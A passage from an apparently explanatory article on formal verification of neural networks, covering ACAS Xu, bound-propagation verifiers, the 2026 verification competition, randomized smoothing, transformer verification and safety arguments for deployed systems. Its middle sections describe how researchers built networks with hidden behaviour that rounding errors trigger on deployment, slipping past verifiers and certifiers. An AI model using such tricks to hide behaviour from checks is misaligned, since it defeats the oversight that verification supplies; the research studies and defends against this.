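Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Its five inputs are the intruder's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The aircraft follows the advice with the lowest score. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the networks accept a continuous range of inputs, and testing leaves the values between test points unchecked.

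This is a much better case for verification than a pedestrian detector, because the inputs are physical quantities and engineers know roughly what the advice should be. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties, including these:

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 4.6 days |
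| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | False for 35 of 36 networks | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | Proved for all 42 networks tested | 11 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for one network | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer | |
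| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for one network | 11 hours |

The two false properties had different causes. The last one exposed a real disagreement between a network and the table. Signs of it had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to fix it by retraining. The other property failed in 35 cases because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. After investigating, the developers decided that this behaviour was acceptable. The requirement was therefore wrong, and the counterexamples helped with validation as much as with verification.

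Reluplex also checked local robustness around five points. At one of them, it found a counterexample within a distance of 0.05 and proved there was none within 0.025. Proofs took much longer for larger regions. At another point, the proof took six seconds for a distance of 0.01 and about four hours for 0.1.

ACAS Xu has since become a standard benchmark. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 186 problems made from the same ten properties. Solving times originally ranged from seconds to days, and competitors now get 116 seconds per problem.

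### Interval bounds

The fastest current verifiers begin by calculating bounds on the output that hold for the whole of *X*. The simplest way is to pass a range of values through the network instead of a single value. For *g*, the input lies between −1 and 1, so the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. The second neuron receives something between −1.5 and 0.5, so its output lies between 0 and 0.5. Then

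$$g(x) \le 1 - 2 \times 0 = 1$$

This bound is true but too weak to prove the limit of 0.6. The output could reach 1 only if *x* were 1 for the first neuron and at most 0.5 for the second. Interval analysis allows this because it doesn't track that both neurons receive the same *x*.

The calculation is an example of abstract interpretation, which replaces the exact set of possible outputs with a simpler set that contains it. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) states that if everything in the larger set satisfies the property, the network does too. The network may also satisfy the property when some of the larger set does not, so a failed proof is inconclusive. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that these methods can make "stupid mistakes" when the larger set is much bigger than the exact one, but that they work well in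 practice.

### Linear relaxation with adjustable slopes

A better bound keeps track of *x*. Suppose that the input *z* of a ReLU lies between *l* and *u*, with *l* negative and *u* positive. Two straight lines then enclose the ReLU:

$$a z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le a \le 1$$

The lower line is valid for any slope *a* between 0 and 1. An upper bound on *g* needs the upper line for the first neuron, which is (*x* + 1)/2, and the lower line for the second, because *g* subtracts it:

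$$g(x) \;\le\; \frac{x+1}{2} - 2a(x - 0.5) \;=\; \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - 2a\right)x + \tfrac{1}{2} + a$$

With *a* = 0, the largest value of the right-hand side is 1, no better than the interval bound. With *a* = 1 it is 3, which is worse. With *a* = 1/4 the *x* disappears and the bound is 0.75. This is the best slope, because the bound is 1 − *a* for smaller slopes and 3*a* for larger ones.

CROWN calculates linear bounds for a whole network, and its successor α-CROWN tightens them by adjusting the slopes with gradient ascent. Every slope in the permitted range gives a valid bound, so a poor search can loosen the bound but not invalidate it.

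Other verifiers use zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points reached from a centre by adding fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. Neurons that depend on the same input share multipliers, so the verifier tracks how their values are related. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) calls zonotopes a good trade-off between efficiency and expressivity. For *g*, the usual zonotope method also gives 0.75, because its fixed slope, *u*/(*u* − *l*), happens to be 1/4 for the second neuron.

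### Branch and bound

The bound of 0.75 is still above 0.6, so the verifier has to split the problem. Splitting at *x* = 0 fixes the state of the first neuron. For *x* between −1 and 0, both neurons are inactive and *g* is zero. For *x* between 0 and 1, the first neuron's output is exactly *x*, and the second neuron's input now lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The bound becomes

$$g(x) \;\le\; x - 2a(x - 0.5) \;=\; (1 - 2a)x + a$$

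At *a* = 1/2 this is 0.5, the true maximum, and the proof is complete.

This procedure, called branch and bound, calculates a bound, splits the problem wherever the bound is too weak, and repeats. For ReLU networks, it turns an incomplete method into a complete one, because enough splits leave only linear pieces. Tighter bounds need fewer splits. A verifier that uses interval bounds and halves each failing range would need six pieces to prove the same property of *g*.

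The number of pieces can double with every level of splitting, so twenty levels may produce about a million. The best tools calculate bounds for many pieces at once on a graphics processor. Dividing the input ranges works well for ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs. But a small colour photograph has 3,072 inputs, and halving each range once would give 2³⁰⁷² pieces, so verifiers of image networks split on neurons instead.

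A verifier never needs to split a neuron that stays active, or stays inactive, throughout *X*, so the difficulty of a problem depends heavily on how many neurons can change state. One competition benchmark, ReluSplitter, rewrites a network to compute the same function with more such neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove.

Memory is another limit, because standard versions of interval bounds, CROWN and α-CROWN keep all their matrices on one graphics processor (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026). In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques for training large models so that several processors can share the work.

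### What verifiers can solve in 2026

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, runs verifiers on rented computers of equal cost. Each benchmark's author sets a time limit, and an answer counts only if it arrives within that limit. Thirteen tools took part in July 2026, and the main track had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks.

The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines α-CROWN with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It had also won in the two previous years. The first of those wins was on a main track of 12 benchmarks, according to Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. The second was on a main track of 16, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

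The runner-up, vibecheck, solved 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Vibecheck combines most of the known methods with a branch-and-bound solver that its developers describe as "maybe new". Their group's older tool, nnenum, solved 1,378, but it entered about half as many benchmarks and uses no graphics processor.

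The networks vary enormously in size:

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Classify sentences that another model has turned into numbers | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | Avoid collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | Classify small photographs with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classify small photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| cGAN | Generate a picture of a vehicle and estimate its distance | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 |
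| VGGNet16 | Classify large photographs | 138 million | 150,528 |

Some benchmark problems cover only a small range of inputs, so solving them does not show that verifiers can handle every network with 138 million parameters. Some of the 18 VGGNet16 problems change only a single pixel. The largest cGAN networks have just five inputs, each confined to a small range. In another benchmark, which tests a camera's view of a room, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

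The 94% figure needs similar care. The safeNLP benchmark, whose networks have one hidden layer of 128 neurons, accounts for 1,080 of the 3,373 problems. However, some image benchmarks exclude problems that plain CROWN could solve. A deliberately simple entry, which searched for counterexamples and then tried CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting, still solved 1,551 problems. The competition is good evidence that verifiers are improving, but the success rate on a new network could be much higher or lower.

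### Training networks that verifiers can handle

Developers can make verification easier by preparing for it during training. In certified training, the training program calculates bounds for a region around each example and penalises the network if those bounds allow a wrong answer. One current method, MTL-IBP, mixes two penalties:

$$L = (1 - \kappa)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \kappa\,L_{\text{interval}}$$

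The first penalty uses the worst input that a quick search can find near the example, and the second uses interval bounds. The coefficient κ sets the balance between them. Interval bounds are usually very loose, but training can adjust the network's weights to make them tighter.

The cost is accuracy. Networks trained only for accuracy get well over 90% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, right. Ladner and colleagues report these results for networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained with MTL-IBP. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN also proved local robustness:

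| Images and permitted change | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
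| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At 8/255, the standard network classifies 5,719 of 10,000 images correctly, and the verifier proves robustness for 3,549 of them. The verifier ran out of time on only 134 images, so for at least 2,036 of the correctly classified images it found a change within the limit that alters the answer. Most of the gap between the two counts comes from the network's lack of robustness, and a faster verifier would not close it.

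The verifier matters more at a perturbation radius of 2/255, where the wide and standard networks can't be ranked by robustness until the undecided images are settled. The wide network is verified as robust on 60.28% of images and the standard one on 66.04%. If every undecided image turned out to be robust, the wide network would reach 74.61% and the standard one 72.62%.

It is unclear how much of the accuracy loss is unavoidable. One theorem shows that networks verifiable with interval analysis can approximate the same functions as networks in general, but according to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, the network constructed in the proof is likely to be exponential in size. The theorem therefore rules out one kind of argument that the loss is unavoidable, but it does not help anyone train a better classifier. A car maker would find it hard to justify a detector that misses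 far more pedestrians in ordinary images in exchange for a guarantee about tiny changes to the pixels.

### Randomized smoothing

A different approach accepts a small chance of error and needs only the network's outputs. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each and takes the commonest answer. The result is a new classifier, *h*, built from the original *f*:

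$$h(x) = \text{the class } c \text{ that maximises } \Pr\big[f(x + \eta) = c\big], \qquad \eta \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The noise η is drawn independently for each input value from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard guarantee in 2019. If the commonest class has a probability of at least *p*, and *p* is above one half, then *h* gives the same answer for every input within a distance of

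$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.9, for example, *R* is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

The guarantee is probabilistic because developers have to estimate *p* from a sample. If the network labels all of 10,000 noisy copies "cat", then by the 3/*n* rule the probability of "cat" is at least 0.9997, with 95% confidence, and *R* is 0.86. With a million copies, *R* would rise only to about 1.13, so certifying large distances requires very many copies even if the network gives every copy the same label.

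This is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image a distance of 1.74. A radius of 0.86 therefore covers changes of about 4/255 to every value at once, but not 8/255.

The main advantage of smoothing is that it works for a network of any size. But the guarantee applies to *h*, not to *f*, so the system in use must also add the noise and take the vote. Certifying every image from a camera that takes 30 a second, at 10,000 copies each, would mean running the network 300,000 times a second. The network also has to recognise noisy images, and more noise allows a larger radius but usually reduces accuracy.

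Some conventional verifiers now also offer a probabilistic mode. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the tool NNV has one that uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets bounds from a sample of outputs. This mode scales better to large networks and inputs, but its guarantees are only probabilistic.

### Transformers and language models

Language models are transformers, which are harder to verify than the networks above, even at the same size. In the attention step, a transformer multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds on such products. For example, if *x* lies between −1 and 1, it places *x* × *x* between −1 and 1, although a square is never negative. The transformer then applies an exponential function to the results, so no number of splits can reduce the network to purely linear pieces.

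The vision transformers in the 2026 competition are correspondingly small. They have two or three layers and are about 60% accurate on CIFAR-10. Their designers also replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with something easier to verify. Each problem allows a change of 1/255. Huang, Wei and colleagues work on tighter bounds for the attention mechanism in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (2026), using adjustable parameters much like the slope *a*.

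For text, choosing *X* is a further problem. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that a verifier that only runs the model may, in the worst case, have to try them all, and concludes that practical verification needs a set of texts with some structure to exploit. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that nobody has an adequate mathematical model of changes that preserve meaning, which makes it hard to use the natural choice of *X*, all the texts that mean the same as a given one.

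The safeNLP benchmark avoids this difficulty by having a language model convert each sentence into 30 numbers. It then draws a box around the numbers for a sentence and its paraphrases, and the verifier checks a small classifier on every point in the box. The proof covers the classifier but not the language model, and it does not apply to any new paraphrase that falls outside the box.

Others verify the language model itself, but for changes to the numbers that represent each token. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* for GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. They believe nobody had verified a model of that size from end to end before. They also analyzed individual attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens to draw on. Earlier research had identified two of these heads as detectors of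 repeated words. Zhang and colleagues could prove that one of them kept its main target under a small change to the input for all 60 test sentences, but could prove this of the other head for only one sentence.

The permitted changes were tiny, however. Even the larger ones, 0.001 to 0.002, were only 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the certificates do not cover replacing a single word. The results that span several layers also depend on an error term that Zhang and colleagues estimated by sampling and then multiplied by a safety factor. They searched for counterexamples in 450 cases and found none, which supports the estimate but does not prove it. They also give a proven bound, which is looser. For a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, their method certified 41.1% of cases and took about 45 minutes for each, while a search for counterexamples suggested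 that up to 90.9% might be certifiable.

Several groups are trying to go further. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies zonotopes to language models, using a verifier called CORA, and accepts incomplete answers in order to scale. ZonoGPT (2026), by members of the team behind the verifier NeuralSAT, aims to develop an abstract domain (a kind of enclosing set, like intervals or zonotopes) for large GPT models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* predicts that verifiers will eventually be able to prove individual properties of models with billions of parameters. That seems plausible for changes as small as those Zhang and colleagues studied. A faster verifier would not be enough for a property such as "never gives dangerous medical advice", because someone would first have to write down *X* and *P*.

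## From a proved property to a safe system

Even when a verifier can handle the network, the property and the set of inputs, its answer is about a mathematical function. An engineer who wants to conclude that a system is safe needs a longer argument:

1. The verifier is right, so the mathematical network has the property.
2. The network running on the device computes what the verifier analysed.
3. The property rules out the hazards that matter.
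4. The rest of the system and its surroundings behave as the proof assumes.
5. Therefore the system is safe.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give the general form of such arguments. In slightly simplified notation, it is

$$(\text{model} \models \hat G) \,\land\, A \;\Rightarrow\; (\text{real system} \models G)$$

Here *Ĝ* is a guarantee about a model, *G* is a guarantee about the real system in its environment, and *A* is all the assumptions that connect the two. Verifiers establish only *Ĝ*. An assessor who is 99% confident in each of the four premises above, but doesn't know how their errors are related, can claim only 96% confidence in the conclusion.

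### Wrong answers from verifiers

In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues count 94 such answers for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for the winner, α,β-CROWN. Of NeuralSAT's 94, 86 were on the sentence classifiers of safeNLP. The count combines two kinds of mistake, and only one of them is dangerous. A tool that reports a violation without a valid counterexample wastes an engineer's time, but a tool that "proves" a false property may put a faulty network into service. (One newcomer, Agate, had 955 bad answers, at least partly because of a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples.)

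False proofs are also hard to detect. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they discover a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may have a better method for transformers, but it also gave ten bad answers on other benchmarks. The competition could not establish whether ACT's additional proofs were correct, because the benchmark's designers had removed most images with counterexamples in advance.

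Two benchmarks address this by using problems whose answers are known in advance. SAT ReLU turns 100 logic problems with known solutions into networks, much as Katz and colleagues did in their NP-completeness proof. SoundnessBench includes counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss. The α,β-CROWN team designed SoundnessBench, and its tool's only wrong answer was on that benchmark. Another tool, CORA, proved 14 of the 60 SoundnessBench properties and gave no answer on the rest, as a sound verifier should when it can't decide.

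α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer on 3,165 problems, which is a good record. If those problems were a random sample of future ones, its error rate would be at most about one in 670, with 95% confidence. That bound is far too weak to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, so a safety case at that level needs some other reason to believe the proof.

### Proofs that a separate program can check

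Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. If a verifier reports that no counterexample exists, it can also output a proof certificate, a record of its reasoning that a simpler program can check. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced a method for producing these certificates with a verifier that splits the problem into cases.

For the two-neuron network *g*, a certificate that *g* never exceeds 0.6 could record the two cases that Reluplex used, with the second neuron inactive or active. The checker confirms that these cases cover every input. In each case, it derives *g* ≤ 0.5 from the inequalities and combines this with the assumption that *g* > 0.6 to get the contradiction 0.6 < 0.5. The check does not depend on why the verifier chose that split. For a real network, the certificate is a tree of splits with a list of multipliers at the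 end of each branch, which the checker uses to add up the inequalities into a contradiction. The 2022 method needs no division, which makes the checker's arithmetic more stable.

The difficulty with certificates is their size, which grows with the number of splits. That number can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out. Later work tries to shrink certificates or to use networks with simpler arithmetic. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) obtained certified answers for 99% of the benchmark queries that had no counterexample. Binarized networks restrict their values to two, such as −1 and +1, so this result does not show that certificates are practical for ordinary networks of the same size. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory certificates as a long-term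 goal for the competition.

Certificates would remove most of the doubt about the first premise, but the proof being checked could still be about the wrong object. *TorchLean* (2026) is designed to prevent one version of this error by using a single definition of the network in the proof assistant Lean, both to run the network and to check its certificates.

### Rounding errors in the deployed network

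Most verifiers reason about real numbers, whereas computers round after every operation. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. Adding from left to right therefore gives

$$2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24} = 0, \qquad 2^{24} - 2^{24} + 1 = 1$$

The order of addition depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of images the device processes at once. Two devices can therefore compute slightly different functions from the same weights.

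Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used these discrepancies to attack MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust. They then found the permitted change that brought the network closest to a different answer, and added tiny random changes until rounding pushed the network over the boundary. They tried 32 images from each of two data sets on five implementations of the same arithmetic, and the attack worked in 82 of 320 cases. It worked on 25 of the 32 colour photographs with the fastest and least precise implementation.

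Jia and Rinard deliberately placed these images at the edge of what MIPVerify could prove, so 82 in 320 is not the rate at which ordinary certificates fail. CROWN, whose bounds are looser, did not certify any of the darkened digits. But when Jia and Rinard also designed the network, they got CROWN to certify a false result too.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, generalised the attack. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the exact mathematical network, and practically sound if they hold for every output that the deployed network can produce. They then built networks that detect where they are running. One detector adds 512 ones, then adds and subtracts a very large number. In that order the sum is 512, but if the large number is added first, rounding discards the ones and the sum is 0. A hidden part of the network changes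 the classifier's answers when the sum is 0.

They tested ten set-ups of eight verifiers, and every set-up missed at least two of the manipulated networks:

| What triggers the hidden behaviour | Set-ups that missed it | Did it occur in deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| Different numerical precision | 10 of 10 | Yes |
| Order of addition, easy version | 0 of 10 | Yes |
| Order of addition, harder version | 6 of 10 | Yes, in one of eight environments |
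| Order of addition, hardest version | 10 of 10 | No |

The result for precision is the most worrying because all the verifiers failed to detect an actual drop in accuracy from 98.11% to 0.11%. In the easy version, changing the number of images processed at once was enough to trigger such behaviour. On one graphics processor, accuracy was 0.11% when the network handled one image at a time and 98.11% when it handled ten.

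A correct verifier is no protection against this. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a certifier that other researchers had formally proved correct and that uses exact arithmetic. It bounds how fast the network's scores can change, and certifies an image if

$$\text{margin} > L\,\varepsilon$$

where the margin is the winning score's lead over another class, *L* is the most that this lead can change per unit of distance, and ε is the permitted distance. Murray added a bias of a million to each neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelled it in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing. In 32-bit arithmetic the cancellation leaves large rounding errors behind, and the search found false certificates for 24 of 9,549 certified images. For a photograph classifier it found 370, or 7.9%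 of those certified.

In untampered networks, Murray's search found no false certificates for test images at the usual distances, but it did find some for specially constructed images at distances below about two millionths. Rounding is therefore a minor concern for a team that trains its own network and checks it at ordinary distances, but a serious one for a regulator or customer who must accept someone else's weights.

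Murray's countermeasure is to add an allowance for rounding to the right-hand side of the test, which lowers certified accuracy only slightly on most of the models tried. Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the precision and order of every operation on the device so that the verifier can follow the same steps. This is somewhat slower, and the proof holds only for one device and software version. Jia and Rinard favour quantised networks, whose values are multiples of a fixed step, because the software can then round away any discrepancy. They warn against verifying a slightly larger ε than necessary instead, since a network can be manipulated so that its rounding error exceeds any margin chosen in advance.

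### Pixel changes and real variation

Local robustness, the property usually proved, covers changes that cameras rarely produce and omits many common ones. For example, a proof may allow each pixel to change by up to 8 brightness steps. Where a dark coat with brightness 40 meets a pale wall with brightness 200, shifting the image by one pixel changes some values by 160 steps, 20 times the limit. The proof therefore doesn't cover the same pedestrian one pixel to the left or in the rain.

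Real variation can considerably reduce a model's accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report that a road-sign classifier correctly identified 96.45% of German signs but only 81.50% of Chinese ones, even though the test included only sign types that both countries use. A robustness proof around each German image would not have predicted this drop.

Verification researchers can describe more realistic input changes by putting a second network in front of the one they want to verify. One competition benchmark joins a digit classifier to a generative network that slants the digits. The verifier varies the numbers that control the slant instead of the pixels. α,β-CROWN proved 64 of the 72 properties and refuted the other eight. These properties are better than ones about pixel changes, provided that the generative network draws slanted digits the way people write them.

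### A controller and its plant

A controller's output affects its next input, so a series of individually reasonable outputs can still lead to a crash. Closed-loop verification analyses the controller together with the plant, the physical thing it controls. One method calculates a set containing every state the system could reach after one step, then after two, and so on. Each set also includes some states the system can't reach, and this excess tends to build up. Another method looks for an invariant, a set of states that the system can never leave once it is inside.

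Consider a simplified aircraft taxiing *p* metres from the centre line. A network *N* receives an estimate of *p* with an error *e*, and its output moves the aircraft sideways:

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + N(p_t + e_t)$$

The aircraft must stay within 2 metres of the line. If it starts there, it is enough to prove that one step cannot take it outside:

$$2 - |p + N(p + e)| > 0 \quad \text{whenever } |p| \le 2 \text{ and } |e| \le 1$$

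*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that α,β-CROWN accepts properties of this form, in which a function must be positive throughout a box. Suppose the network has learned to correct half of the estimated offset, so *N*(*z*) = −*z*/2. The next offset is then at most |*p*|/2 + |*e*|/2, which is 1.5 metres, and the property holds for every future step.

The proof depends on the limit on *e*. If the camera mistakes a shadow for the centre line and is wrong by 5 metres just once, the next offset can be 3.5 metres. The proof also depends on the equation for the plant, since a wet taxiway may change how far the aircraft moves.

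Such proofs are now feasible for small systems. In one competition benchmark, the property had to hold throughout a bounded state space of up to six dimensions. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 problems, proving six safety certificates and refuting six. In another, on the stability of a small drone, two tools solved all 80 problems and no other solved more than nine. However, this benchmark replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate them, which made the problem easier for verifiers. A proof applies to a real drone only if the imitation is accurate enough, which the proof does not establish.

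### When the input is a camera image

A camera makes the loop much harder to verify because nobody has an exact formula for the image that a given scene will produce. Peper and colleagues write the whole loop as

$$o_t = g(s_t, e_t), \quad \hat s_t = h(o_t), \quad u_t = \pi(\hat s_t), \quad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, u_t)$$

The camera *g* turns the true state *s* and the surroundings *e* into an image *o*. The perception network *h* estimates the state, the controller π computes an action *u*, and the plant *f* moves to the next state. Engineers may know π and *f* well, but they have to make assumptions about *g*.

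One option is to replace the camera with a generative network. A competition benchmark based on a taxiing aircraft does this with an image generator that has four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent everything else in the surroundings. The verifier can handle four inputs easily. But the proof covers only images the generator can produce, and two numbers are unlikely to capture rain, glare, worn paint and other aircraft.

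Another option is to assume a limit on the perception error, as in the example above, and prove the rest. This is called a perception contract. It isolates the assumption, but someone still has to show that the limit holds for every image, which is what made perception hard to verify.

Peper and colleagues replace the fixed limit with probabilities estimated from data. For each region of states, they calculate a range for the probability of each possible estimate, then find the lowest probability of safe behaviour that any combination within those ranges allows. This is the first of their two probabilities. If it is 0.99 but the second, the probability that the model still covers a new environment, is 0.7, the evidence supports only about a 69% chance of a safe run (0.99 × 0.7). The ranges hold only with a stated statistical confidence. In their simulated car, the network estimated only the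 position, and the controller received the exact speed.

Engineers can sometimes design a system so that the proof doesn't depend on the learned component. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes an emergency-braking system with three distance sensors. The manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser's if there is no rain or snow. The learned camera component has no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three readings, so if the radar and laser are both within a metre of the true distance, the median is too, whatever the camera reports. A proof in Lean can cover the conditions under which both guarantees hold, and simulation tests cover the rest.

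If the guaranteed conditions make up 80% of driving and *n* tests in the other 20% produce no failures, the overall failure rate is at most 0.2 × 3/*n*, a fifth of the bound that the same number of tests would give without the proof. Combining proof and testing in this way seems the most practical use of formal proof for a system with a camera. The bound depends on the manufacturers' guarantees, on the 80% figure and on a simulator that represents bad weather realistically.

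Assumptions of this kind are often missing from published work. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance. They found that assumptions about sensing and perception were frequently vague, and papers rarely stated their assumptions about neural components. Engineers can test an assumption, or monitor it during operation, only if it is stated.

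### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

Some researchers want to apply this kind of argument to much more capable AI systems. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not.

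This has the same form as Wing's *E*, *M* ⊨ *P*, and Wing and Seshia are among the paper's authors. The emergency-braking example is a small instance, with a simulated road as the world model and a minimum distance as the specification. The proposal is far more ambitious because it would have to cover systems that write software, run laboratories or give advice.

Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world, and that nobody has adequate models for the threats people fear most. To prove that a DNA-synthesis machine will never make anything harmful, for example, someone would need to predict what an arbitrary sequence can do in a human body. Better proof techniques would not supply that knowledge or the measurements needed to apply it.

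Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They require only a model that is adequate for the task, not a complete model of the world, and it can represent ignorance by allowing a range of possibilities. They also expect AI to help build the models. The first reply is sound for narrow tasks. A model for a braking system can allow for any road friction between two limits without a theory of tyres. The objection still holds for DNA synthesis, where a model broad enough to cover everything biologists don't know might rule out nearly every useful sequence.

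Proofs are becoming easier to produce. Murray developed the machine-checked proofs for the rounding method with Claude Code and ChatGPT, and the AI-written verifier vibecheck had no incorrect answers on record in the 2026 competition. If a trusted program checks a proof, it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI system found it. Easier proof production weakens the old objection that formal verification takes too much expert labour, and it could let developers prove a property again after every retraining, or against several rival world models.

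It does much less to answer Dickson. Murray still had to audit the definitions, the axioms and the statements of the main theorems, because a proof checker cannot check whether these describe the intended network. For a physical system, someone would also have to audit the world model and compare it with measurements. If proofs become easier to produce, these audits may become more important. A program that searches through thousands of designs for one with a valid proof will tend to find any design that is safe only because of a mistake in the model, much as a search for failures in a simulator finds flaws in the simulator.

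## Operating conditions, changing data and retraining

The emergency-braking proof relied on a laser whose guarantee does not hold in rain or snow. Test results and failure rates also hold only under certain conditions, so engineers write down the conditions under which they intend a system to work, called its operational design domain. The term comes from the car industry. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes a definition that includes "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions" as well as features of the road and the traffic.

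A condition is either inside the domain or outside it, however rare it is. The operational profile adds how often each condition occurs in use. The training distribution describes how often each kind of input occurs in the data developers collected. Two cities can run the same driverless bus in the same domain but have different profiles if one gets more rain. If the developers collected most of their data in a desert, neither profile will match the training distribution.

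### Fog that nobody listed

Suppose the domain of such a bus is daylight, speeds up to 40 km/h and rain up to 5 mm an hour. The developers collected their images in summer, and visibility in those images was always at least 300 metres. One autumn morning, fog reduces visibility to 60 metres. The bus is still inside its stated domain, because it is driving slowly in daylight with no rain, but the network has never received images like these.

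*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) calls such data "novelty". The data lie inside the domain as written, but would lie outside it if the engineers had included one more parameter, in this case visibility. The engineers can add that parameter once someone thinks of it, which may be after an accident.

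Kaakai and colleagues also show that a network's operating domain can be narrower than the aircraft's. In their example, a learned component assists with take-off at speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. Because there are too few data on take-offs below sea level, the engineers restrict the network to altitudes of zero and above, and the surrounding software has to handle take-offs below that. The example also mistakenly sets the speed range too narrow, since heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off.

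*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes building the domain from the data, with a mathematical function centred on each sample. Dense fog would then fall outside the domain automatically. However, a bus company has to decide in the morning whether the weather permits a service, and a dispatcher cannot apply a rule like "close enough to our samples". A boundary drawn around the data also cannot show that the data lack something the service needs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the limits set for a system do not always match the limits of its data. Engineers therefore probably need both descriptions and a way to compare them.

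### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers built and tested a model on and the data it meets in use. Let *x* be an input and *y* the right answer, or label. Their joint distribution during development can be split in two ways:

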